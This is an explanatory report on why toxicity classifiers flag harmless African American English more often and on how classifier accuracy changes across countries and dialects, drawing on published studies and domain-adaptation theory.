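Sap and colleagues compared people's ratings of posts with scores from Perspective API, a widely used commercial toxicity classifier. For anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people with stronger racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of other people, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. For AAE posts, the scores were closer to the ratings of people who believed in a single correct English. These results don't explain why the scores are closer to some people's ratings than to others'. A direct test of whether annotators' beliefs affect a classifier would train two classifiers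 on the same posts, each with a different group's labels, and compare their errors.

Recruiting a representative panel would not always solve the problem. If speakers of African American English made up 10% of the annotators, and only they recognised a tweet as harmless, most of a randomly chosen group of five would label it abusive 99% of the time.

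## Why harmless African American English is flagged more often

When a classifier flags one group's posts more often than another's, it may be making more mistakes about that group, or the group may be posting more abuse. A group's flag rate is the share of all its posts that the classifier flags, while its false positive rate counts only its harmless posts. The two are related as follows:

flag rate = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate

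The table applies this formula to three invented groups.

| Group | Prevalence of abuse | Recall | False positive rate | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 60% | 5% | 6.1% |
| B | 10% | 60% | 5% | 10.5% |
| C | 2% | 60% | 9.5% | 10.5% |

Group B posts more abuse than group A, while the classifier more often flags group C's harmless posts by mistake. Because the classifier flags groups B and C equally often, nobody could tell these two cases apart from the flag rates alone.

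Calculating a false positive rate requires knowing which posts are harmless, and the labels may be wrong more often for one group than for others. Suppose a group writes 1,000 harmless posts and annotators wrongly label 200 of them abusive. A classifier trained on similar labels flags all 200, plus 40 of the other 800. A held-out test scored against these labels would give a false positive rate of 40 out of 800, or 5%, when the true rate is 240 out of 1,000, or 24%.

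Researchers sometimes confuse flag rates with false positive rates. For *How AI Fails*, Subhojit Ghimire ran toxic-bert, a freely available toxicity classifier, on 10,000 tweets in African American English (AAE) and 10,000 in Standard American English (SAE). The average score was 0.28 for AAE and 0.15 for SAE, and the classifier flagged more of the AAE tweets at almost any threshold. Ghimire reports this as a gap in false positive rates, but it is a gap in flag rates, because the tweets had no toxicity labels and Ghimire assumed that all of them were harmless.

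### Errors in two widely used collections

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, used the 2016 dialect model to estimate how likely it was that each tweet in the Davidson and Founta collections was in AAE. This estimate correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the Davidson collection and at 0.35 with "abusive" in the Founta collection. The correlations with the hate speech labels were much weaker, at −0.06 and 0.14. *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (2021) reports a similar contrast. In one dataset, 94% of AAE texts had a toxic label, compared with 36% of SAE texts. In another, 8% of AAE texts and 7% of SAE texts had a hate label. Annotators evidently judged AAE tweets rude far more often than hateful.

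Sap and colleagues then trained a neural network classifier on each collection and tested it on held-out tweets. The table shows how often the classifiers gave a tweet a label that its annotators had not given it.

| Training collection and mistake | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson: wrongly classified as offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Davidson: wrongly classified as harmless | 1.1% | 7.9% |
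| Founta: wrongly classified as abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Founta: wrongly classified as normal | 4.2% | 30.5% |

White-aligned tweets benefited twice: the classifiers wrongly flagged fewer of them and let more of the bad ones through.

The problem does not show up in overall accuracy. The Davidson classifier was more accurate on AAE tweets (94.3%) than on white-aligned ones (87.5%). It could reach that accuracy despite a 46.3% error rate on harmless AAE tweets only if annotators had labelled at least 87% of the AAE test tweets offensive. The classifier could therefore do well on AAE by calling almost every tweet offensive.

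The false positive rates in the table are calculated as if the crowd workers' labels were correct. If the workers mislabelled harmless AAE, the true rates are probably higher, as in the invented example above.

The team also ran both classifiers on two sets of tweets without abuse labels. The 2016 dialect model grouped the tweets in the first set. The second set came from 3,184 white and 374 African American survey participants who had stated their own race.

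| Classifier and label | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets | African American authors | White authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, "offensive" | 38.7% | 18.5% | 20.0% | 13.5% |
| Founta, "abusive" | 24.6% | 11.4% | 10.8% | 7.4% |

These figures are the classifiers' average probabilities for each label, so they resemble flag rates. Sap and colleagues had to assume that the average tweet is equally toxic in either dialect. The second test addresses the common objection that the dialect labels are only estimates. The gap remained when users reported their own race, although it shrank from a factor of about 2.1 to about 1.5. Some shrinkage is expected because many African Americans tweet in SAE.

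### Five datasets and two matched words

In 2019, Davidson and colleagues tested five datasets: the Davidson and Founta collections, one by Waseem and Hovy, a partly overlapping one by Waseem, and one that Golbeck and colleagues built to study harassment. They trained a simple word-based classifier on each, then estimated how often it flagged tweets by users whose language matched that of Black or white neighbourhoods.

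| Training dataset | Category | Black-aligned tweets | White-aligned tweets | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Davidson | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Davidson | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Golbeck | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Founta | Hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| Founta | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

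Racism in the Waseem and Hovy dataset was the only category that the classifier assigned significantly more often to white-aligned tweets (0.3%) than to black-aligned ones (0.1%).

These are all flag rates, and the team acknowledged that the two groups of tweets might contain different amounts of abuse. To reduce this problem, they compared tweets that contained the same word. They did this for two words, a variant spelling of a racial slur and a common sexist insult.

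They concluded that the disparities usually persist after matching, though most are smaller. For example, the Waseem and Hovy classifier labelled 14.7% of black-aligned tweets containing the slur as sexist, compared with 10.0% of white-aligned ones. But the Davidson and Founta classifiers each put more than 99% of both groups' tweets with the slur into either of their two harmful categories, and flagged nearly every tweet with the insult. For these two, the remaining disparities were in which harmful label a tweet received. The Founta classifier, for instance, labelled 7.4% of black-aligned tweets with the insult as hate speech, compared with 2.7% of white-aligned ones.

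The two words explain only part of the Davidson classifier's overall gap, which was 13.8 percentage points (it flagged 22.2% of black-aligned tweets and 8.4% of white-aligned ones). The slur was about 2.1 points more common in black-aligned tweets, and the insult 1.2 points. Even if the classifier flagged every tweet containing either word, that would account for only about 3.3 points, so roughly three quarters of the gap must come from other words or from what the tweets were about.

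### Swearing and grammar

Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022) looked at swearing more broadly in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*. They fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, separately on the Davidson and Founta collections, and ran both classifiers on 50,000 tweets that the dialect model had scored at 0.9 or higher for African American English. They then replaced the swear words in about 6,000 of those tweets with milder ones.

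The Davidson classifier flagged 98.6% of these 6,000 tweets before the change and 66.0% after it. For the Founta classifier, the share fell from 95.7% to 56.5%. Both classifiers flagged a tweet about why a wrestler didn't "beat the hell out of" another, but classified it as normal when "hell" was replaced with "h***", even though the meaning was the same.

Even the reworded tweets were flagged more than twice as often as the full set of 50,000, which had rates of 29.4% and 25.3%. Some of the reworded tweets may have been hostile in any wording. The rewording was also imperfect, since 11 of 50 checked tweets still contained a swear word or had changed in meaning.

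To test whether grammar affects the labels, the team listed phrases such as "she been" and "they done" in four categories. In the three categories with enough tweets to analyse, the Davidson classifier labelled between 27.9% and 28.7% of tweets offensive, almost the same as the 28.5% for all 50,000 tweets. This is fairly weak evidence that grammar makes no difference. All the tweets probably contained AAE, so the comparison cannot show how the classifier would treat the same sentences in SAE. The lists also included "gonna" and "wanna", which speakers of many dialects use.

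A swear word can also be part of the grammar in AAE. For example, "I saw his ass yesterday" can mean "I saw him yesterday". In 2019, Perspective API gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 95% and the second 6%. Replacing the swear word in such a sentence also removes a feature of the dialect.

### How the words became associated with abuse

A classifier learns from its training tweets which words are associated with abuse, and both the selection and the labelling of those tweets can lead it to associate AAE with abuse. The Davidson collection was gathered by searching for a list of keywords, so nearly all of its AAE tweets contain one. Even if every label were correct, a classifier trained on the collection could learn that other features of AAE predict offensive language.

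Founta and colleagues sampled tweets mostly at random, yet the correlation in their collection was almost as strong, which suggests that keyword sampling is not the only cause. But this test is imperfect, because 27% of the published tweets are labelled "abusive", while they estimate that at most 3% of all tweets are abusive. Either the collection contains more deliberately selected tweets than its description suggests, or its annotators labelled a lot of ordinary swearing as abuse.

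Perspective API's toxicity scores correlated with estimated AAE at 0.31 in the Davidson collection and 0.45 in the Founta collection, but at only 0.06 among 100,000 random tweets from the 2016 dialect collection. The link between AAE and swearing therefore seems much stronger in abuse datasets than on Twitter as a whole, which suggests that sampling contributes a good deal.

Sap and colleagues tested whether information about dialect or race changes how people label tweets. Five crowd workers labelled each of 1,351 tweets from the two collections under each of three conditions. A control group saw only the text, a second group also saw the tweet's estimated dialect, and a third saw the text and the author's likely race. The table shows the results for AAE tweets.

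| Information given | "Yes", offensive to someone | "Yes", offensive to me |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Likely race of author | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information significantly reduced how often workers thought an AAE tweet could offend someone, but only information about race significantly reduced how often they found it offensive themselves.

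The experiment changed more than one thing at once, because the instructions for the second and third groups also explained that certain words, including the variant slur, are usually harmless in AAE, and gave examples of harmless posts. About three quarters of the workers were white, and some workers may have been following these instructions or trying not to appear prejudiced. The results are therefore good evidence that annotators' labels depend on what they know about a tweet's author, but they do not prove that the labels given without this information were wrong. The team also did not train a classifier on the new labels to measure how much its errors would fall.

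### Reclaimed slurs

Members of a group sometimes adopt a slur against them as a term of friendship or pride. HateCheck includes such uses among its harmless test cases because a classifier that reacts to the word alone will misclassify them. In the Founta collection, removing tweets that contained the variant slur reduced the correlation between AAE and the label "hateful" from 0.14 to 0.05. The correlation with "abusive" rose slightly, to 0.38. Reclaimed slurs can therefore explain most of the association with hate in that collection, but not the stronger association with abuse.

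Perspective API is now deprecated, and platforms are replacing it with moderation tools built on large language models. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested whether four of these tools and four general models handle reclaimed slurs better. They used 300 posts that contained a slur against Black people, gay people or women. Annotators from the relevant community had judged about 59% of the posts to be reclaimed uses.

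Always answering "reclaimed" would give 59% accuracy. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation system did better, and only when the instructions explained reclamation. On the slur against Black people, almost every system agreed with the annotators less often than expected by chance. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post as harmful, but its developers designed it to check requests to chatbots. Some of the models date from 2024, so current ones may do better.

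The community labels are also uncertain. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), six people labelled the posts containing the slur against Black people, and their agreement was only 0.06 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A majority vote among people who agree so little is a poor standard for any classifier, so choosing annotators from the affected community doesn't by itself make labels reliable enough to calculate a false positive rate.

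### The same content in two dialects

The groups' tweets might still differ in content, since people in different neighbourhoods may discuss different things and some may post more insults. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, Nery and colleagues, 2024) compared texts from YouTube, Twitter and two sets of interviews. Texts that used many AAE expressions received substantially higher toxicity scores, even when the speakers were discussing nearly the same subject. This makes differences in topic a less likely explanation, although people can discuss the same topic with different degrees of hostility.

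Rewriting a text in another dialect controls for content much better. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) uses this method to test filters that check requests to image generators before the system draws anything. GPT-5.4 rewrote 2,400 harmless image descriptions from SAE into five other varieties of English. Because the rewritten descriptions should be as harmless as the originals, any difference in how often the filters flag them is a difference in false positive rates.

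| Variety | Open-source filter | OpenAI's moderation system |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 15.6% | 0.2% |
| AAE | 32.4% | 0.1% |
| Chicano English | 43.8% | 0.2% |
| Singaporean English | 21.3% | 0.3% |
| Indian English | 15.7% | 0.2% |
| Jamaican English | 8.0% | 0.2% |

The open-source filter gave a description of an unmade bed and a laptop a score of 0.07 in Standard American English and 0.69 in African American English. Unfamiliar spelling alone cannot explain this gap, because the false positive rate barely changed when the team added enough random typos to the Standard American English descriptions to shift their numerical representations as much as the dialect had.

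This is stronger evidence that dialect itself can cause false positives, at least in one filter, than any comparison of tweets. However, no native speakers checked the rewritten descriptions, and a machine's imitation of AAE may exaggerate the dialect's features. GPT-5.4 also changed both vocabulary and grammar, so the experiment does not separate their effects.

The results for older classifiers do not apply to every newer one. OpenAI's system flagged almost no harmless descriptions in any variety, but it caught fewer harmful requests in AAE (26.9%) than in SAE (30.0%), a weakness that false positives alone would not reveal. A system that rarely flags anything can easily have a small gap in false positives between varieties, and the test didn't include swearing between friends, where the evidence from tweets suggests most mistakes occur.

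### Why automatic corrections helped little

Several teams have tried to correct classifiers without collecting new data. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, used adversarial training, in which a second program tries to detect a text's dialect from the classifier's internal representation. Training rewards the classifier for making this difficult while still detecting abuse. The paper reports a substantial fall in false positives for AAE, but *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* describes the improvement as small.

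The latter study tested other methods on the Founta collection. In one, the team first trained a simple model that used only a tweet's estimated dialect, then trained the main classifier alongside it so that the classifier would gain little from relearning what dialect already predicted. In another, they kept only the third of the training tweets that were hardest for a classifier, because training on easy examples may make it rely on superficial clues. The table compares these methods with ordinary training and with changing the labels. The last two columns show flag rates for authors who reported their own race.

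| Method | False positive rate, AAE tweets | Flag rate, African American authors | Flag rate, white authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| Training with a dialect model | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% |
| Hardest third of tweets | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% |
| Changed labels | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% |

Keeping the hardest tweets reduced false positives for AAE. It also reduced flags for white authors, and the ratio of Black authors' flag rate to white authors' rose from 1.74 to 1.84. Changing the labels lowered that ratio to 1.53.

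The likely reason is that the first two methods leave wrong labels in place. A classifier that ignores estimated dialect can still learn from individual swear words, which the labels link closely to abuse. In another experiment, the team trained the classifier to rely less on swear words. False positives among tweets containing them fell from 65% to 44%, but overall accuracy on the existing labels also fell, from 94.2% to 89.7%. Some of that drop may come from correct predictions that were counted as errors because the labels were wrong.

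To change the labels, the team had GPT-3 rewrite AAE tweets from the training data in white-aligned English. When a tweet was labeled toxic but the original classifier classified the rewritten version as harmless, they changed the label to harmless. This affected 954 of the 8,260 AAE tweets labeled toxic. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and on average agreed with 84% of them.

The method assumes that a tweet and its translation should have the same label, but GPT-3 often removed swearing when translating. It changed "Retweet if you fuck with this" to "Retweet if you like this", which preserves the meaning, but removing the swearing from a real insult could also remove the offence. The team presented the method as a demonstration, warned against using it in practice and recommended recruiting AAE speakers or experts as annotators.

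Adding dialect examples worked much better in Kim and colleagues' study, where the labels did not depend on how annotators understood AAE. When the filter was trained only on SAE, its false positive rates for the other varieties differed from its SAE rate by an average of 11.5 percentage points. When 1% of the training examples, or about 40 requests, were in other varieties, the difference fell to 0.1 points. But this filter classified nearly every request correctly, so its task was far easier than judging real tweets, where annotators often disagree about what is harmless.

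## Why accuracy in one population may not carry over to another

Distribution shift is any difference between a classifier's training data and the data people later use it on. Adding text from the new population helps with some kinds of shift but not others. For example, adding examples of a dialect can teach a classifier words that were missing from its training data, but it cannot settle a disagreement about which posts are abusive.

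In the usual notation, *x* stands for a text and *y* for its correct label. The probability of drawing a post with a particular text and label can be split up in two ways:

p(*x*, *y*) = p(*x*) × p(*y* | *x*) = p(*y*) × p(*x* | *y*)

Here p(*x*) is how common the text *x* is, and p(*y*) is how common the label *y* is. For the label "hateful", p(*y*) is the prevalence of hate. The term p(*y* | *x*) is the probability that a given text deserves the label, and p(*x* | *y*) is how common the text is among posts with that label.

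### Texts, prevalence and judgements

*A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) describes covariate shift as a case where p(*x*) differs between two populations while p(*y* | *x*) stays the same. The two populations write different things but would agree on the label for any given text. For example, Americans who know the Nigerian Pidgin greeting "How you dey?" would call it harmless, as Nigerians do. A classifier trained on American posts may get it wrong because it has learned nothing useful about "dey".

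Vocabulary can differ greatly within one country. Blodgett and colleagues examined words that were at least twice as common in one of their dialect model's categories as in the others. A dictionary of 627,685 words lacked 79.1% of those typical of the African American category and 58.2% of those typical of the white category. *Trans-EnV* rewrote six test sets from Standard American English into 38 varieties of English, and the accuracy of seven large language models fell by up to 46.3%. If the rewriting preserved the meaning, the correct answers stayed the same, and the fall came only from the change in the texts.

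Under label shift, p(*y*) differs while p(*x* | *y*) stays the same. For example, hateful posts may be rarer in one population than in another but look the same in both. This also changes p(*y* | *x*) for ambiguous texts, as *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) notes. Suppose the word "die" appears in 10% of hateful posts and 1% of harmless ones. If 10% of all posts are hateful, a post containing "die" has a 53% chance of being hateful. If only 1% are hateful, the chance is 9%. The best guess for that post changes from hateful to harmless, even though people in both populations would label it the same way.

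Concept shift means that people in the two populations would label the same text differently. For example, Tonneau and colleagues point out that the four-letter abbreviation of "Pakistani" is neutral in Pakistan and a racial slur in the United Kingdom. Similarly, telling a woman "vete a fregar" ("go and do the washing-up") is a sexist insult in Spain. In much of Latin America, the verb "fregar" also means to annoy, so a reader there could take the phrase as "go and bother someone else", which is rude but not sexist.

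*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* calls concept shift the hardest kind of dataset shift for any learning method, because no method can withstand arbitrary changes in how texts relate to labels. A classifier that has correctly learned the British use of the abbreviation fails in Pakistan because the abbreviation is used differently there.

Apparent concept shift can disappear when a classifier uses more of the context. *NAIJAHATE* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues, 2024), a study of hate speech on Nigerian Twitter, reports that one classifier trained on American posts gave very high hate scores to a common greeting in Hausa, a language of northern Nigeria. The greeting contains a string of letters that is an antisemitic slur in the United States. The label differs between the countries if it is based on that string alone, but anyone who recognises the whole phrase as Hausa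 would call it harmless, so the underlying problem is unfamiliar text. The abbreviation for Pakistani is harder to resolve because even a complete sentence may not reveal which country it came from. A classifier that also had the author's location could in principle learn both uses, but only from labelled examples of both.

### The same classifier at four prevalences

Label shift alone can turn a precise classifier into an imprecise one. Precision follows from prevalence, recall and the false positive rate:

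precision = prevalence × recall ÷ [prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate]

The table applies this to 100,000 posts and a classifier with 60% recall and a 1% false positive rate. The prevalence for research datasets and the lower Nigerian prevalence come from *NAIJAHATE*, and the other two come from *HateDay*.

| Posts | Prevalence of hate | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
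|---|---|---|---|---|
| English hate speech datasets | 31% | 18,600 | 690 | 96% |
| Indian tweets, one day | 1.7% | 1,020 | 983 | 51% |
| Nigerian tweets, one day | 0.3% | 180 | 997 | 15% |
| Nigerian tweets, 2007–2023 | 0.16% | 96 | 998 | 9% |

In every row, the classifier recognises the same share of hateful posts and wrongly flags the same share of harmless ones. Precision would fall from 96% to 9% as hateful posts become rarer even if Nigerians and Americans wrote identically, so the drop alone does not show that the classifier fails to understand Nigerian English. To reach 50% precision at the lowest prevalence with the same recall, the classifier would need a false positive rate of about 0.1%, a tenth of its current rate.

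The lowest prevalence is uncertain because Tonneau and colleagues found only 49 hateful tweets in a random sample of about 30,000. The true figure could plausibly be from 0.12% to 0.22%. Precision would then be between 7% and 12%, a difference that matters little in practice.

A classifier's recall and false positive rate stay the same across populations only if hateful posts in one resemble hateful posts in the other, and harmless posts resemble harmless ones. In *HateDay*, Tonneau and colleagues found that attacks on religious groups, mostly Muslims, made up 41% of hateful tweets in India, while the Kenyan sample contained none. Hatred based on caste appeared only in India. A classifier that recognises racist posts well and religious hatred badly would have lower recall in India even if everyone agreed on every label.

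The mix of harmless posts also varies between populations. Offensive tweets that were not hateful outnumbered hateful ones by 2.5 to 1 in French and by 19 to 1 in Portuguese, and classifiers often confuse the two categories. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 20% of offensive but non-hateful posts and 0.1% of all other harmless posts. Its false positive rate is 0.5% if 2% of harmless posts are offensive, and 2.1% if 10% are. The calculation in the table is therefore the simplest case, since using a classifier in another country would usually change several of these quantities at once.

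### A limit on error in the new population

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on a classifier's error in a target population:

target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ

Error here means the share of posts the classifier gets wrong. Developers already estimate the source error with a held-out test.

The divergence measures how much the two populations' texts differ, in ways that matter to the type of classifier in use. Take any two classifiers of that type and count how often they disagree about source posts and about target posts. Half the divergence is the largest gap between those two rates that any pair of classifiers can produce. This definition involves no correct labels, so developers can estimate the divergence from unlabelled posts. They do it by training a program to tell source posts from target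 posts:

divergence = 2 × (1 − share of source posts misassigned − share of target posts misassigned)

The divergence is 0 if the best such program does no better than guessing and misassigns half of each set, and 2 if it makes no mistakes.

The last term, λ (lambda), is the lowest sum of source-population error and target-population error that any single classifier of a given type can achieve. When λ is large, no classifier of that type works well for both populations.

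The proof starts with a target post that the classifier gets wrong. Either the best joint classifier also gets it wrong, or the two classifiers disagree about it. The classifier's target error is therefore at most the joint classifier's target error plus the rate at which the two disagree on target posts. By the definition of divergence, that rate exceeds their disagreement rate on source posts by at most half the divergence. They can disagree on a source post only if one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate on source posts is at most the sum of their source errors. Since the joint classifier's source and target errors sum to λ, the classifier's target error is at most its source error plus half the divergence plus λ.

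Suppose a classifier gets 5% of American posts wrong, the best program for telling American posts from Kenyan ones misassigns 45% of each, and λ is 3%. The divergence is 2 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.2, and half of it, 10%, counts toward the limit on the classifier's error rate for Kenyan posts, which is 5% + 10% + 3% = 18%. Estimates from a sample of posts need an additional allowance for chance, which shrinks as the sample grows.

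This is a worst case, and the real error could be 5% or lower. Two populations' texts can also differ a lot in ways that have little to do with the task. If a program could tell the two sets of texts apart perfectly, half the divergence would be 1, and the formula's upper limit on the error would be uninformative because it would exceed 100%.

A low limit on error also does not guarantee that a classifier detects hate speech. Where hate speech is rare, even a program that never flags anything has a very low error rate. The theorem is more useful for identifying where errors can come from than for predicting how a hate speech classifier will perform.

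### Why unlabelled local posts are not enough

A developer moving a classifier to a new country can often collect millions of local posts cheaply, while labels cost money. Training a language model on those posts can make it represent local and American texts more similarly, which reduces the divergence. But the source error depends on source posts and their labels, and λ depends on the labels in both populations, while unlabelled posts contain no information about how local people would label them.

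Suppose that British and Pakistani users write exactly the same posts, 2% of which contain the abbreviation for Pakistani. British annotators label all of those posts hateful and Pakistani annotators label them all harmless, but they agree about everything else. A classifier that reproduces the British labels perfectly has a source error of 0, and the divergence is 0 because the posts are identical. Any single classifier gives each post containing the abbreviation the same label in both countries, so it is wrong in one of them, and λ is 2%. The British classifier's error in Pakistan is also 2%, which is exactly the limit.

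A million unlabelled Pakistani posts would only confirm that the texts match. A random sample of 500 posts with Pakistani labels would include about ten that contain the abbreviation, and the developer would almost certainly notice that the classifier was wrong about all ten.

Local text can sometimes reduce λ as well. Before training on Nigerian tweets, a model may be unable to distinguish the Hausa greeting from the slur inside it, so no classifier built on the model could label both correctly. Training on unlabelled Hausa could fix that, but it could not resolve cases where the two populations really do judge the same text differently.

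A classifier may fail to transfer even if the two populations agree about every label. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives a simple example in which posts lie along a line and a classifier can only choose a cut-off point. Source posts occupy the odd-numbered positions and all have one label, while target posts occupy the even-numbered positions and all have the other. With enough positions, no cut-off can separate the two sets much better than chance, so the divergence between them is close to zero. A classifier trained on the source posts still gets nearly every target post wrong, even though no post appears in both sets and so no text has conflicting labels.

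They also prove that, without labelled examples from the target population, no method can guarantee success even if the two populations agree on labels and write similar texts. The same is true if the populations agree on labels and some classifier works well for both. A common remedy is to give more weight to source posts that resemble target posts, but in some of their examples this makes the results much worse. These are worst-case results, and they don't show how often real posts behave this way.

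Few posts, except very short ones, appear word for word in two countries, so researchers can rarely check directly whether people there would label the same text differently. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the usual measure of concept shift has no definite value for texts that occur in only one population. Their alternative measure pairs each source text with target texts that have similar numerical representations, then averages the difference between the labels of each pair.

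Developers can estimate this measure from labelled samples of both populations. Chen and Xia tested it on enzyme data, coloured digits and pictures in different styles, so its value for hate speech is still unclear. Its results would depend heavily on how the text is represented. If the representation placed the Hausa greeting close to antisemitic posts, the measure would indicate a difference in judgement when the only difference is an unfamiliar language.

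The surest way to find out whether people in two places judge posts differently is to show them the same posts, as Lee and colleagues did in five countries. Their results suggest that labelling rules for hate speech can differ substantially between populations, although Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues expect two populations' labelling rules to differ little.

### "Built on Americans, therefore unfit elsewhere"

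Written out in full, this common argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Most of the classifier's training posts and labels came from Americans.
2. People in the target population write differently, post a different amount of abuse, or judge posts differently.
3. These differences change the classifier's errors on the task in question.
4. The resulting errors are too many, or too serious, for the intended use.
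5. Therefore, the classifier is unfit for that population.

The people who label a dataset often come from a different population than the people who wrote the text. Most of the people who labelled Founta and colleagues' tweets were not American, so a classifier trained on those tweets learns how an international group of crowd workers interpreted largely American writing.

Whether a classifier is accurate enough depends on what people want it to do. In *NAIJAHATE*, the best classifier was far too inaccurate to delete tweets automatically, but it could still help moderators choose what to read. If they read only the 1% of tweets with the highest scores, about 9,200 a day, they would find 60% of the hateful ones. To find 76%, they would have to read ten times as many.

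The argument also assumes that the classifier is fit for use in the United States. In *HateDay*, Perspective API had the highest average precision on both Indian tweets (42.9%) and American ones (12.3%). India's higher score is probably due in part to its higher prevalence of hate, so the gap is weak evidence that the system classifies Indian tweets better. The low American score is still good evidence that building a classifier largely on American data does not ensure that it works well on American posts.

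The two remaining premises depend most on the task. When people sort news by topic, their judgements barely vary between populations. Readers in Karachi and Chicago would both label a report on a cricket match as sport, and "football" refers to different games in Britain and the United States, but both are sport. A classifier trained on American news might have learned nothing about the word "wicket", but that is a difference in the texts rather than in people's judgements, and unlabelled local news can help with it.

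Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues make a similar point about grammar and sentiment, which they consider largely stable because both depend on general properties of language. For such tasks λ should be small, and the American origin of the training data is a weak reason to expect a classifier to fail elsewhere. The exceptions are categories defined from one country's point of view, such as HuffPost's "World News".

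Judgements of hate vary much more. Wherever two countries' labels differ, any single classifier must be wrong in one of them, so for Singapore and South Africa λ is at least 26% on Lee and colleagues' posts. Some of this disagreement is chance, since the study's randomly mixed panels often disagreed too. But American and British labels matched slightly more often than the mixed panels' labels did, so differing judgements would only slightly reduce the accuracy in Britain of a classifier trained on American labels. They could reduce its accuracy much more in Singapore.

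Lee and colleagues found that agreement tended to fall as the cultural distance between two countries rose (correlation −0.66). This is suggestive at best, because the figure comes from only ten pairs of the same five countries. Agreement was also lower on posts collected in Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Africa (76.2%) than on the mainly North American ones (80.5%). Testing only on American posts could therefore make the countries' judgements look more alike than they are.

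Sarcasm lay behind many of these disagreements. To recognise it, readers have to know what the writer could not seriously mean, and that often depends on local politics or recent events. *BESSTIE* (Srirag, Joshi and colleagues, 2024) reports that models did better on Australian and British English than on Indian English, especially in detecting sarcasm. The argument that accuracy may not carry over is therefore reasonable for hate and sarcasm, but it is too broad if it covers every other population.

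Language models can also predict text less well for some social classes within a country, even when their performance does not differ significantly between countries. In *Classist Tools*, Cercas Curry, Talat and colleagues (2024) collected 95,000 lines of dialogue from 19 films and television series set in the United States and the United Kingdom. They measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a language model predicts a text. For the three models they tested, perplexity did not differ significantly between the two countries. In the American shows, once they took race into account, dialogue from lower-class characters had higher perplexity than dialogue from better-off ones. This difference was significant for two of the models, particularly for white characters.

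This evidence is limited. Scriptwriters invented the dialogue, and the researchers assigned class and race largely by show, so an apparent difference between classes could come from differences between a few writers. One of the series they counted as American, *Trailer Park Boys*, is Canadian. Perplexity is also only an indirect measure of how well a classifier would work.

Real posts show a similar gap within the United States. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), a report on the Gopher language model, used Blodgett and colleagues' tweets and found higher perplexity for the African American collection than for the white one at every model size. Larger models predicted both collections better, but the gap did not close.

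When groups within a country differ this way, a classifier's overall error depends on each group's share of the posts. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls a change in those shares sub-population shift. If a classifier gets 4% of one group's posts wrong and 12% of another's, its overall error is 4.8% on a platform where the second group writes a tenth of the posts, and 8% on one where it writes half. A developer could therefore see a larger rise in errors after moving a classifier between two American platforms than after moving it from an American newspaper's comment section to a British one.

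## What tests across countries show

Researchers can check whether a classifier works in another country by training it on one country's texts and testing it on another's. The two sets of texts usually also differ in publisher, topic or method of collection, so a fall in accuracy can have several causes. Testing the classifier on another dataset from the training country helps separate these causes.

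### American and British news

In *Do All Good Actors Look The Same?*, Horne, Gruppi and Adalı (2020) tested classifiers that judge from an article's text whether it came from a reliable outlet. They took 1,000 articles from each of 15 outlets in the 2018 edition of NELA-GT. Five were reliable American outlets (ABC News, NPR, USA Today, CBS News and PBS) and five were reliable British ones (the Telegraph, the Independent, the Guardian, the BBC and the Evening Standard). The other five, including Infowars, were unreliable outlets, regardless of country.

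The team converted each article into either 194 measurements of features such as style, complexity and emotion, or 100 numbers that a program learned to compute from the text. They then trained classifiers using random forests, which combine many decision trees, and support vector machines, which separate categories by the widest possible gap.

Each classifier learned to separate one country's reliable articles from the unreliable ones. The tests then used new articles from outlets it had seen, articles from outlets withheld from training, and articles from the other country's reliable outlets. The table shows accuracy averaged over both countries and all versions of the measurements.

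| Method | New articles, known outlets | New outlets | Other country's outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 87% | 59% | 70% |
| Support vector machine | 87% | 80% | 55% |

Horne and colleagues conclude that such classifiers do not generalise across countries, even countries that share a language. The lowest score supports this conclusion, with one support vector machine trained on American news recognising only 41.3% of reliable British articles. But the random forests did better on the other country's outlets than on new outlets from the country they were trained on. Averaged over all twelve results, accuracy was 66% on new outlets from the same country and 65% on outlets from the other country.

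These two figures are not fully comparable. The test on new outlets included unreliable ones, which the classifiers got wrong more often than reliable ones. The test abroad seems to have contained only reliable articles, so a program that labeled every article reliable would have scored 100%. Leaving out unreliable outlets should have made the test abroad easier, so the support vector machines' drop from 80% to 55% is the study's best evidence that country affects performance.

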